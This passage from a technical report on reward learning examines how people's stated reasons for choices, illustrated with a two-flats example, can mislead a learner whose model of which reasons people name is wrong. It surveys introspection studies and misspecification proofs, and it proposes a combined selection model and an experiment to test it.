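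Choice blindness is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that people don't know why they chose, but it still shows a problem for reward learning. Some people who knew they had picked the other photograph still gave a reason for picking the one they were shown. An annotator who clicks on the wrong chatbot answer by mistake might also defend it when asked why, and the learner would treat the reason as further evidence that the annotator preferred that answer.

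### Reporting one's own weights

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on what people know about their choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, shown in a table with nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices and calculated how closely the reported weights followed the fitted ones.

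| Choices | Participants | Average correlation | Leaving out people who used only one attribute | Three most important attributes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

About half of the people who chose between homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. The last two columns show that neither relying on a single attribute nor merely knowing which attributes one ignored explains most of the accuracy.

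The researchers also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, but made it a stricter test. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one participant and earned more money for describing that person's weights more accurately. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, clearly lower than the participants' correlations for their own weights. The participants' reports therefore meet the standard Nisbett and Wilson proposed, that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

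This does not prove that people looked inward, because they might have remembered earlier choices of the same kind or had theories about themselves that a stranger would not share. Morris and colleagues think these alternatives are unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. For a reward learner, it matters more that people have this knowledge than how they got it.

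The result surprised specialists. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Designers of reward learners had made a similar judgement in 2024, when *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* concluded that people find weights much harder to specify than rankings. Most people seem able to rate attributes after 100 choices, although accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

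However, the conditions were favourable to self-knowledge. Participants saw every attribute in a table and were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People choosing a real flat may know less about influences that aren't listed in a table, such as the flat's smell, the street or a talkative agent.

The participants also reported their weights over 100 choices, not the cause of any one choice. A tenant could know that fire safety matters a lot to them and still have to work out that it played no part in choosing A over B. Morris and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how they had chosen, but did not analyse the answers in this study. A selection model has to predict which of the known causes people mention, and those answers would show this.

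Participants were less accurate about their method of choosing. Between 35 and 47 per cent reported their whole method correctly, compared with 17 per cent by guessing. Only 40 per cent seemed to add up the attributes in the graded way that a linear reward assumes. The others took shortcuts, such as counting every attribute they cared about equally, or noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. An honest report may therefore fail to match a learner's weights because the learner has the wrong model of how the person chose.

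Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge about food choices. In that study, 471 people made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes and then ranked the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent gave the top rank to the attribute that counted most in their choices, hardly more than the 11 per cent expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in estimating how much each attribute counted, since simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that about 100 choices were necessary. Food may also be a harder case, because habit and appetite affect what people eat.

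### Reasons and the history behind them

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "why". The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes a person's reasons for an intentional action from the causal history of those reasons. A reason is a belief or desire that the person had in mind and took to favour the action. The causal history is whatever led them to have that belief or desire, such as their mood, upbringing or character, and they need not have been aware of it.

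"I wanted a short commute" gives a reason, something the tenant liked about flat A. "I was tired that day" is part of the causal history. The tenant did not count tiredness in the flat's favour, but it may explain why a short journey seemed so attractive. Both explanations can be true of the same choice.

A learner should treat the tenant's reason as evidence about the weight of the commute, and the remark about tiredness as evidence that this weight was different from usual on the day of the choice. If the weight was twice as high that day, the commute would contribute 3 instead of 1.5, flat A's lead would grow from 0.5 to 2, and the chance of choosing A would rise from 62 to 88 per cent. A learner that ignores the remark will overestimate how much the tenant normally cares about commuting. If it treats "tired" as a feature of the flat, it will look for a difference in tiredness between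 A and B and find none.

The distinction also suggests another interpretation of the stocking experiment. A shopper may have picked the pair on the right because they believed it had a finer weave, and its position may have caused that belief. They would then be right about their reason without knowing what led them to believe it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, that sceptics test whether people know the psychological causes of a decision process when they should test whether people know the process itself. The experiment cannot show whether the shoppers had this belief before the interviewer asked. If they did, the answer "the weave" is good evidence that they value a fine weave, even though the stockings did not differ in it.

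### Justifications made up afterwards

Suppose the tenant preferred flat A because they saw it last, and thought of the rent only when somebody asked. Then "the rent" is not the real cause of the choice. It may still be informative, because people defending a choice normally pick something they think counts in its favour, and this tenant picked the rent over, say, the balcony. That is useful evidence if a reward learner should learn what people would stand by, and not everything that sways them. Few tenants would want a flat-hunting program to learn a preference for whichever flat they see last.

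The argument works best if the justification is particular to the person and they hold to it in other choices. If the tenant also takes the cheaper flat when the viewings are in the opposite order, they clearly value low rent. But if nearly every tenant would defend flat A by its rent, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests, we learn little about what this tenant in particular values from hearing them do so.

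Even a sincere and personal justification shows only that the tenant counts low rent as an advantage, not how large an advantage it is. A learner that assumes advantage-weighted selection would also infer that the rent probably contributed more than the commute, though it may have contributed nothing. Suppose a learner thinks it 50 per cent likely that the rent influenced the choice. Tenants name the rent half the time when it influenced them, and 40 per cent of the time when it did not, because it sounds sensible. The answer "the rent" then raises the probability only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56, whereas a learner that assumes people name only real causes would raise it to 1.

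The mistake is more serious when the learner has to work out what the named feature looks like from the same data. An annotator might prefer longer chatbot answers without noticing it, and explain each choice by saying that the answer was more accurate. If the learner could check accuracy separately, it would find that the answers often did not differ in accuracy, but otherwise it may learn to recognise accuracy by length. The chatbot would then give long answers, which the learner would record as accurate, even though the annotator would not endorse length as a goal.

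Justifications can also change what people value. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, used choice blindness to shift people's religious attitudes. If citing the rent to defend choosing flat A makes the tenant care more about rent, their later choices will match the justification even though it was false when they gave it. The learner could then wrongly infer that rent had mattered from the beginning.

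A learner can avoid some of these errors by estimating two sets of weights, one for what drives the person's choices and one for what the person endorses. It would estimate the first set from choices and the second mainly from justifications. The two sets may differ, as they do for the annotator who picks long answers but praises accurate ones. More data would make both estimates more precise, but the designers would still have to decide which set the chatbot should follow.

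## What a wrong selection model does to the inferred reward

A tenant who knows exactly why they took flat A can still mislead a learner. If the tenant tends to mention unusual features, but the learner assumes that people name whatever contributed most to the choice, the learner will mistake a habit of speech for a preference. The size of the error is easy to calculate for a simple mismatch like this.

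### A bonus for unusual features

Let cⱼ be the contribution of feature j to the choice. The learner uses the signed rule, so it expects people to name feature j with a probability proportional to exp(cⱼ). In fact, people add a bonus bⱼ, which is larger the more unusual the feature is or the more the listener would learn from hearing about it:

P(j) = exp(cⱼ + bⱼ) / the sum of exp(cₖ + bₖ) over every feature k

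Suppose the learner gets an unlimited number of reasons for one pair of flats, all from tenants with the same weights. It looks for contributions ĉ that make its own formula match how often tenants name each feature. For any two features j and k, this requires

ĉⱼ − ĉₖ = log(P(j) / P(k)) = (cⱼ + bⱼ) − (cₖ + bₖ)

Each inferred contribution therefore equals the true one plus its bonus, plus a constant a that is the same for every feature:

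ĉⱼ = cⱼ + bⱼ + a

A bonus that is equal for every feature would disappear into the constant, but unequal bonuses distort the inferred reward. Collecting more reasons does not correct the distortion, because people's answers depend only on the sum of each feature's contribution and its bonus. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes the general problem that the same behaviour usually fits many combinations of a reward and a model of how people act on it.

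In the two-flats example, suppose balconies are rare and tenants are eight times as likely to name the balcony, relative to the other features, as the signed rule predicts. The bonus is then log 8, or 2.08. The flats are equally safe, so the learner knows that fire safety contributed 0, which sets the constant to 0.

| Feature | True contribution | Share of answers the signed rule predicts | Actual share of answers | Inferred from reasons alone | Inferred from reasons and choices |
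|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 2 | 47% | 21% | 2 | 1.94 |
| Commute | 1.5 | 29% | 13% | 1.5 | 1.44 |
| Balcony | 1 | 17% | 63% | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| Fire safety | 0 | 6% | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Size | −4 | 0.1% | 0.05% | −4 | −5.89 |

Rent really contributes 1 more than the balcony, but the learner concludes that the balcony contributes 1.08 more than rent.

### The closest wrong model

The contributions inferred from reasons alone add up to 2.58, which implies that tenants would take flat A 93 per cent of the time, but real tenants take it 62 per cent. No set of weights fits both the reasons and the choices, because the learner's model is misspecified, meaning it makes false assumptions about how people behave.

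The last column of the table shows the compromise that makes all the data most probable if every tenant who takes flat A gives one reason. The balcony keeps nearly all of its false bonus. To match the choices, the learner makes flat A's smaller size count against the flat by 5.89 instead of 4. It can easily do this because tenants hardly ever mention size. A mistaken assumption about how people talk about balconies therefore makes the learner overestimate how much tenants mind a small flat.

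Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when a learner fits the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons that do not follow it, the fit converges, with enough data, to the closest Bradley-Terry model. The closest model is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's real probability to the probability the model gives it. The same principle applies when a learner fits a selection model by maximizing the probability of the observed reasons. The closest wrong model can still predict the answers fairly well when its weights are far from the truth.

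*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves that, with linear weights, a Bayesian learner's probabilities also concentrate on the closest wrong choice model, so the learner's uncertainty doesn't reveal the error. Suppose a learner starts with equal probabilities for the true weights and for a false set in which rent contributes 1 and the balcony 2. Each answer of "the balcony" multiplies the odds in favour of the false set by 2.7, and each answer of "the rent" divides them by the same factor. After 20 reasons in the proportions shown in the table, the odds are about 4,000 to 1 in favour of the false set.

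### How far comparisons correct the error

More choices between A and B would not help, because the learner can always adjust the weight of size to match them. It needs a comparison in which only the balcony and the rent differ, such as two flats identical except that one has a balcony and the other costs 200 euros less. Tenants with the true weights take the cheaper flat 73 per cent of the time, but the learner that relied on reasons predicts 25 per cent.

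If the learner uses both kinds of data, its prediction for this pair is an average of 25 and 73 per cent, weighted by the number of answers of each kind.

| Direct comparisons for each reason that names rent or the balcony | Predicted chance of taking the cheaper flat | Inferred lead of rent over the balcony |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | −1.08 |
| 1 | 49% | −0.03 |
| 3 | 61% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.79 |
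| 100 | 73% | 0.98 |

The true lead is 1, and collecting more of both kinds of data in the same proportion does not bring the learner any closer to it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds a similar dependence in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the language model cannot represent the true reward, the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data and can even reverse people's preferences.

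Other feedback may compensate for a false assumption about one source. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained a learner on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together, then gave it a false assumption about one of them. In two simulated grid worlds, the learner kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when the assumption concerned comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38 to 50 per cent when it concerned demonstrations. Learners that used a single kind of feedback sometimes kept as little as 10 per cent.

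Those tests mostly concerned how noisy the feedback was and did not include stated reasons. A bonus for balconies pushes every answer in the same direction, so it may distort the inferred reward more than noise does. The result for demonstrations also suggests that a faulty source can spoil the whole estimate.

Comparisons can correct the reasons only if the choices themselves are free of the same bias. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice between options 1 and 0 as

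log-odds of choosing option 1 = η + β × (reward of option 1 − reward of option 0)

where β depends on how much attention the person pays to the comparison and η covers habits and whatever catches the eye. If η is simply the difference between a bonus for one option and a bonus for the other, and β is the same for every pair, a learner that fits the Bradley-Terry model will add each option's bonus to its reward. This is the same algebra as in the balcony example. If balconies attract tenants' attention both when they choose and when they explain, the comparisons will seem to confirm the misleading reasons.

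Differences in attention between pairs can cause further mistakes. In one of Xing's examples, the true order from best to worst is A, B, C. People prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 88 per cent. The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted reward ranks B above A because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does. Xing also found signs of such distortion in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. The votes contained a circular pattern, larger than chance would produce, that no single reward function can represent.

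### Features on which the options are equal

Errors can also arise without bonuses. A tenant who mentions only real differences between the flats never names fire safety, because the flats do not differ in it, but the signed rule predicts it in 6 per cent of answers. The learner can fit its absence only by giving more weight to the features that tenants do name, which lowers the predicted probability of naming a feature whose contribution is fixed at 0.

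Suppose tenants follow the combined rule from the section on contrast, naming only the three advantages of flat A, with probabilities given by the softmax. If we add 2 to each advantage's contribution, the contributions rise from 2, 1.5 and 1 to 4, 3.5 and 3. The learner still predicts the same ratios between the three answers, but it now gives fire safety a probability of only 0.9 per cent. If the two sets of contributions started out equally likely, the inflated set is about 300 times as probable as the true one after 100 reasons that don't mention fire safety. With an unlimited number of reasons and nothing else to limit them, the contributions would grow without bound. A longer list of features makes the problem worse, because the signed rule then predicts that people will name equal features more often.

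The learner gets the differences between the three contributions right, but their ratios are too close to 1. The rent saving counts twice as much as the balcony to the tenant, but only 1.33 times as much in the learner's estimate. This matters when the learner has to make trade-offs, because it values a balcony at 150 euros a month when the tenant would pay only 100.

Again, choices between A and B do not reveal the mistake, because the learner can fit them by raising the penalty for size to 10. The mistake shows up in comparisons where only one feature differs. Tenants choose a flat with a balcony over an identical one without it 73 per cent of the time, while the inflated weight predicts 95 per cent. If the learner gets one such comparison for each reason, spread evenly over the three advantages, it estimates their contributions at about 2.4, 1.9 and 1.3.

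The learner may also undervalue fire safety, which has a true weight of 5. As long as the two flats in each pair are equally safe, the signed rule leaves this weight at its starting value. If that value is 0, a program that searches for flats would give up a point of safety to save 10 euros a month, although the tenant would do so only to save more than 500.

The less cautious reading of silence, which Peng and colleagues decided against, would make matters worse. It could produce a comparison in which flat A wins despite being a point less safe than B, when the tenant would make that choice only about 1 per cent of the time. The swaps they adopted change nothing here, because the two flats are equally safe. The learner could infer the weight on safety only from choices between flats that differ in safety. A few would be enough, because tenants would take the safer of two otherwise identical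 flats 99 per cent of the time.

### Reasons that people stop giving

Suppose the program now displays "low rent" in a list of what the tenant cares about, and the tenant sees no point in repeating it. Relative to other reasons, they name the rent a tenth as often as before, which amounts to a bonus of log 0.1, or −2.3. "The rent" falls from 47 to 8 per cent of the tenant's answers, and its inferred contribution falls from 2 to −0.3. Under the signed rule, a saving of 200 euros now looks like a slight drawback, even though the tenant's preferences have not changed.

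If the program responded by suggesting more expensive flats, the tenant would probably complain about the rent. The estimate would rise, the tenant would again assume that the program had understood, and the cycle could repeat. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even reward learners with more realistic models of human mistakes have generally assumed that people's behaviour doesn't change over time. Tenants break that assumption when they adjust their reasons to what the program seems to know.

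A few comparisons between flats that differ only in price would reveal this error. The tenant still chooses the cheaper flat 88 per cent of the time, while a learner that relies on the recent reasons predicts 42 per cent.

### When small errors stay small

No selection model will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for learners that watch people perform a task. They measured the model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's real and assumed behaviour, and the reward's error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

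Hong and colleagues first show that even a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within the limit but for whom the squared error in the reward is more than half the largest possible. They prove this by constructing a person who departs from the model at the recorded actions and nowhere else, though they consider such a person unlikely to exist.

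Under a further condition, they proved a reassuring limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The condition requires the logarithm of the behaviour's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, if increasing the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, increasing it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though it seems natural.

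Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip, cared too much about the near future, or were still learning the task. Small errors in the learner's model of these people led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where they were trying to land improved as its model moved from near-perfect play towards the way they really played.

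The two errors also grow together as the balcony bonus increases. If tenants are twice as likely to name the balcony as the signed rule predicts, the model's error is 0.045 and the squared error in the balcony's contribution is 0.48. If they are eight times as likely, the errors are 0.51 and 4.3, each roughly ten times as large.

However, the guarantee does not automatically extend to reasons, because they may not provide the required curvature. Adding the same amount to every contribution leaves the signed rule's probabilities unchanged, so reasons alone provide no curvature in that direction unless some feature's contribution is known. Under the causal-strength formulas, raising the rent's contribution from 2 to 2.4 in the close choice also leaves the probabilities unchanged. If people explain their choices as those formulas describe, a small error in the model could accompany a large error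 in the rent's weight.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are less optimistic. Their 2022 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identifies which departures from the standard models of behaviour leave the inferred reward intact, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this to errors of different sizes. For the usual models of people who make random mistakes, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong model is tolerable only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for someone with a similar reward.

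The bonus fits this description because tenants with the eightfold bonus give reasons exactly as unbiased tenants would if the balcony contributed 3.08. The learner's assumption is therefore tolerable only if 3.08 is close enough to 1. The description doesn't cover tenants who never name equal features. With any finite weights, the signed rule gives every feature a probability above 0, so the learner's model can't reproduce how these tenants give reasons.

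Skalse and Abate also proved that, under the usual models, a small change in behaviour does not always produce a small error in the reward. Something similar can happen with reasons when their contributions are nearly equal. If rent contributed only 0.1 more than the balcony, a tendency to name balconies 11 per cent more often would reverse their order.

They show that an arbitrarily small mistake about how much people discount the future can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This result does not apply to a single choice between two flats, which involves no sequence of actions over time. They also show that a wrong noise parameter β does no harm in their setting, because it only rescales the reward. The same would be true here if the learner used only reasons. But if it also uses choices, and people's reasons follow a β of 3 while it assumes 1, the reasons imply a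 total lead of 1.5 for flat A and the choices imply 0.5. The learner then has to distort some of the weights to reconcile them.

Skalse and Abate also disagree with Hong and colleagues about how to measure the error in the inferred reward. They object that two reward functions can be close in squared distance and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. They also find the curvature condition hard to interpret, and point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data seldom determine.

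### Misjudging what a person could have said

A learner can also be wrong about the set of answers the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they did not notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

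Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid containing lava. Each simulated person picked the best route they could think of, but the robot assumed they had picked from a different set of routes. In 24 trials for each kind of mismatch, the researchers measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right set.

| Could the person have given the best answer? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
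|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps with the real set | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlaps with the real set | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mismatches did not matter. The high average in the last row came from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. These could happen when the route the person picked was the worst in the robot's assumed set. The robot then inferred that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in the lava.

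The same reversal can happen with reasons. Suppose a form offers only "balcony", "fire safety" and "size", and the tenant ticks "balcony". If the learner models the options as "rent", "commute" and "balcony", it will infer that the balcony contributed the most of the three, when it contributed the least.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that, when in doubt, a designer should assume a large set of possible answers. This advice is risky for a learner that uses the signed rule. If the set includes many features on which the options do not differ, the learner will give too much weight to the features people name, as it did in the fire safety example.

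### Misjudging the kind of speaker

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as optimism or short-sightedness, and compared a learner that modeled the bias with one that assumed only random mistakes. The second learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the people and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they never consider a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they considered both will infer that the distant reward is not much larger.

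The learner that started at even odds and ended at 4,000 to 1 against the truth after 20 reasons would also have done better to ignore those reasons.

Knowing the type of bias was often enough in these simulations, even when the learner was wrong about its strength. Similarly, in the balcony example, a learner that assumes a fourfold bonus when the real one is eightfold infers that rent leads the balcony by 0.31. The true lead is 1, but the learner still puts the two features in the right order.

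Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can be useful if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, so their driving revealed more about their preferences than that of drivers who planned seven steps ahead. Similarly, a tenant who avoids repeating "the rent" will name more of their other reasons, which helps a learner that models why the tenant avoids it.

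One important mistake about a speaker is to misjudge whether they are trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared literal people, who simply pursue their goal, with pedagogic people, who act so as to inform a robot. A literal robot assumes that it is watching a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes that it is watching a teacher. Milli and Dragan proved that, when the person and the robot share the same goal, the four combinations always rank as follows, with ties possible:

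1. Pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. Literal robot, pedagogic person
3. Literal robot, literal person
4. Pedagogic robot, literal person

The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a teacher, so that pair does at least as well as a teacher with a literal robot. Teaching is supposed to help a literal robot, so a teacher with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with one. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore at least as bad as failing to notice that someone is teaching.

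The test of this prediction used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or dangerous. In one condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other, they also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant.

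One explanation is that not everyone in the teaching condition taught as the pedagogic model assumed. That model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

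This counts against assuming that people who state their reasons list everything that matters, which is a strong assumption about teaching. If a tenant gives just one reason, a learner that assumes this will draw conclusions the tenant never intended from what they left out. But the proof does not cover every cooperative speaker, because it assumes that teaching helps a literal learner. A tenant who stops mentioning the rent because the program seems to know about it is trying to help, but a learner that uses the signed rule does worse as a result.

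Milli and Dragan also proved that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can lead to worse conclusions about what they want. Their numerical example can be restated with nine tenants. Three care most about price, and two of them say "rent" while one says "location". The other six care most about space, and two of them say "location" while four say "size". Model 1 predicts these proportions exactly. Model 2 is also right about the first group, but expects two thirds of the second group to say "location" and one third "size".

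Model 1 makes the nine answers four times as probable as model 2 does. But if the learner assumes the two groups are equally common, model 1 gives a probability of 0.125 to the correct grouping of all nine tenants, and model 2 gives 0.148. The difference comes from the three tenants who say "location". Model 1 leaves the learner undecided about them, while model 2 favours the second group, which is right for two of the three. Model 2's error about what people say happens to offset the learner's error about how common the groups are. If the learner knew that the second group was twice as large, model 1 would give 0.148 and model 2 would give 0.128.

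## Building and testing a better selection model

Contrast, rarity and the listener's knowledge may all affect which cause a person names, and a learner can account for all three. Researchers have used the same function, a softmax, to turn scores for contribution, causal strength and usefulness to the listener into probabilities, so a learner can add the three scores before applying it. The combination below is this report's own proposal, built from published parts, and nobody has tested it.

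### A combined model

Each possible reason j gets a score:

score(j) = β₁·contribution(j) + β₂·strength(j) + β₃·news(j)

Strength is the feature's causal strength, or 0 if the feature did not favour the chosen option. News is 1 if the reason would tell the listener something new and 0 otherwise. The probability that the person names j is then

P(j) = (1 − ε) × exp(score(j)) / (the sum of exp(score(k)) over every k) + ε/n

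where n is the number of possible reasons and ε is a small chance that the person gives an arbitrary one.

The model is Hwang and colleagues' advantage-weighted selection when β₁ = 1 and the other three settings are 0. Changing β₁ adds the noise parameter their formula lacks, and using the absolute value of the contribution gives the rule Basu and colleagues fitted. If only β₂ is above 0, people choose reasons by causal strength alone. If only β₃ is above 0, they choose reasons only to inform the listener. If β₁, β₂ and β₃ are all 0, people name reasons at random, and the learner can infer nothing from the reasons they name.

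Suppose the tenant explains the choice of flat A to a relative who already knows about the rent and the commute but not the balcony. The table uses β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3, β₃ = 1 and ε = 0.05, which are illustrative values, not estimates. The causal strengths are for a close choice in which the tenant imagines flats similar to the actual one.

| Feature | Contribution | Causal strength | News | Signed rule | Combined model |
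|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 2 | 0.32 | 0 | 47% | 19% |
| Commute | 1.5 | 0.52 | 0 | 29% | 21% |
| Balcony | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 17% | 57% |
| Fire safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6% | 2% |
| Size | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1% |

The arbitrary reasons also protect the learner from overconfidence. With these settings, every answer has a probability between 0.01 and 0.96, so no single answer can change the odds between two sets of weights by more than a factor of 96.

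### What the learner needs to know

Each term requires information that the choice itself does not supply.

| Term | What the learner must know | Where it could get this |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The foil | The rejected option, if the question names it |
| Causal strength | What is usual, and how consistently the person chooses | Counts of the options the person has seen, and repeated comparisons |
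| News | What the person thinks the learner knows | A record of the conversation, or a statement in the question |

The last of these may be the easiest to control. A program can begin with "I know the rents of both flats but nothing about what you like", so the tenant has less to guess. It is harder to establish what is usual, because a designer can't learn the rules or the tenant's own habits by counting flats on the market. The designer could ask other people to rate how surprising or improper each feature would be.

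Causal strength also takes more computation than contribution. It depends on which combinations of advantages would have been enough, so the learner has to recalculate it for every set of weights it considers. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations to check.

### Separating weights from naming habits

A learner can't tell from reasons about a single pair of flats whether the tenant values short commutes highly or just likes to mention them. Reasons about several pairs can separate the two if the commute time saved varies between pairs, because the commute's contribution to the choice grows with the minutes saved, while a fixed bonus for mentioning commutes does not.

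Suppose the rent always contributes 2. One tenant gives each minute of the commute a weight of 0.1 and has a bonus of 1.5 for naming the commute. Another gives each minute a weight of 0.2 and has no bonus. The table shows how often each tenant would name the commute, as a multiple of how often they would name the rent, with β₁ = 1.

| Minutes saved | Weight 0.1, bonus 1.5 | Weight 0.2, no bonus |
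|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 55 |

The two tenants give identical answers at 15 minutes but different answers for the other pairs. In a graph of the logarithm of these ratios against the minutes saved, the line's slope gives the weight and its height gives the bonus.

This works only if the bonus stays fixed. A 30-minute saving may be rarer than a 5-minute one, and the tenant may mention it more for that reason alone, so the experimenter has to make all the savings equally common among the flats people see. A feature that is either present or absent, such as a balcony, has no slope to measure. To find its weight, the learner also needs choices, such as one between a balcony and a lower rent. It also needs choices to separate β₁ from the scale of the weights, because it can estimate only their product from reasons alone.

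The experimenter can also keep the flats being compared the same and change what is normal. One group could first look through 20 flats where only one has a balcony, and another group through 20 where 15 have one. Both groups would then choose between the same pairs of flats and explain their choices. Advantage-weighted selection predicts that both groups will give the same reasons. If the first group names the balcony more often, rarity probably matters, unless seeing few balconies also made people value them more, which the experimenter could check by comparing the two groups' choices.

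### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed so far compared several selection models on the reasons people gave for their own choices, with an independent estimate of those people's weights. Existing collections of reasons are not well suited to such a comparison either. In the collection that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes, the median annotator made 67 comparisons, which might be enough to estimate a few weights. But each choice was among four chatbot answers, so a reason may contrast the chosen answer with any of the other three.

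*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes another collection, in which 16 annotators compared pairs of research reports and justified each choice in one to three sentences. But the guidelines asked for the dominant reason, so the answers would reveal little about which reasons people give unprompted. The researchers used the justifications only to check quality, not for training.

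A better experiment could start from the study by Morris and colleagues, in which people chose between homes described by nine attributes. It would have three stages:

1. Each participant makes about 100 comparisons without giving reasons, and the researchers fit that person's weights.
2. The participant chooses between new pairs and answers "Why this one rather than the other?" in their own words. The pairs vary in how close the choice is and how rare each advantage is, and the instructions vary what the listener already knows.
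3. The participant makes further comparisons without reasons, which the researchers set aside for testing.

The first stage has to come before participants explain any choices, because giving reasons may change what they choose. Raters who don't know the fitted weights would match each written reason to an attribute. Participants would also rate how much they think each attribute matters to them, so the researchers can check whether reasons follow people's actual weights or the weights they believe they have.

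The researchers would then fit each selection model to some participants' reasons and measure how much probability it assigns to the other participants' reasons. One of the models should ignore the weights and predict the reason most people give for a given pair. If no other model predicts better, Nisbett and Wilson's theory is roughly right for these choices, and the reasons people give are little evidence about them as individuals.

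If people followed the combined model with the settings in the table, 20 reasons for choosing flat A would typically favour that model over the signed rule by about 5,000 to 1. A real study would need many more reasons, because the researchers would have to estimate the settings and each person's weights.

The second test is how well each model recovers the reward. It is needed even if a model predicts reasons well, because Milli and Dragan proved that a model that predicts behaviour better can still lead to worse conclusions about what people want. A learner would receive only ten of a participant's choices, with their reasons, and predict the choices from the third stage. Its accuracy with each selection model could then be compared with that of a learner given the same ten choices without reasons.

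### Better questions

A learner can avoid some of these problems by asking a question that leaves the person less to select. The question can name the rejected flat, which fixes the foil, or ask what would have reversed the choice. Flat A leads by 0.5, so a tenant who knows their own preferences will say they would have switched to B if A had cost 50 euros more a month, had a commute 5 minutes longer, or been 2.5 square metres smaller. From these answers, the learner can infer without a selection model that 50 euros a month, 5 minutes and 2.5 square metres are worth the same to the tenant.

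However, the tenant may be bad at imagining choices they did not make. The learner can check by showing them the altered pair. If A costs 50 euros more, the tenant should pick each flat about half the time. The question is less precise for a balcony, because the answer "I would have taken B without it" shows only that the balcony contributed more than 0.5.

The learner needs to ask about drawbacks separately, with a question such as "What is better about B?", which would probably bring up the size of flat A. In the mushroom study by Peng and colleagues, asking about every feature was slow and frustrating, so a learner should probably ask only about the features whose weights are most uncertain. It should also accept "I don't know", as Basu and colleagues' program did, because a forced answer may be arbitrary.

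### When the robot names the feature

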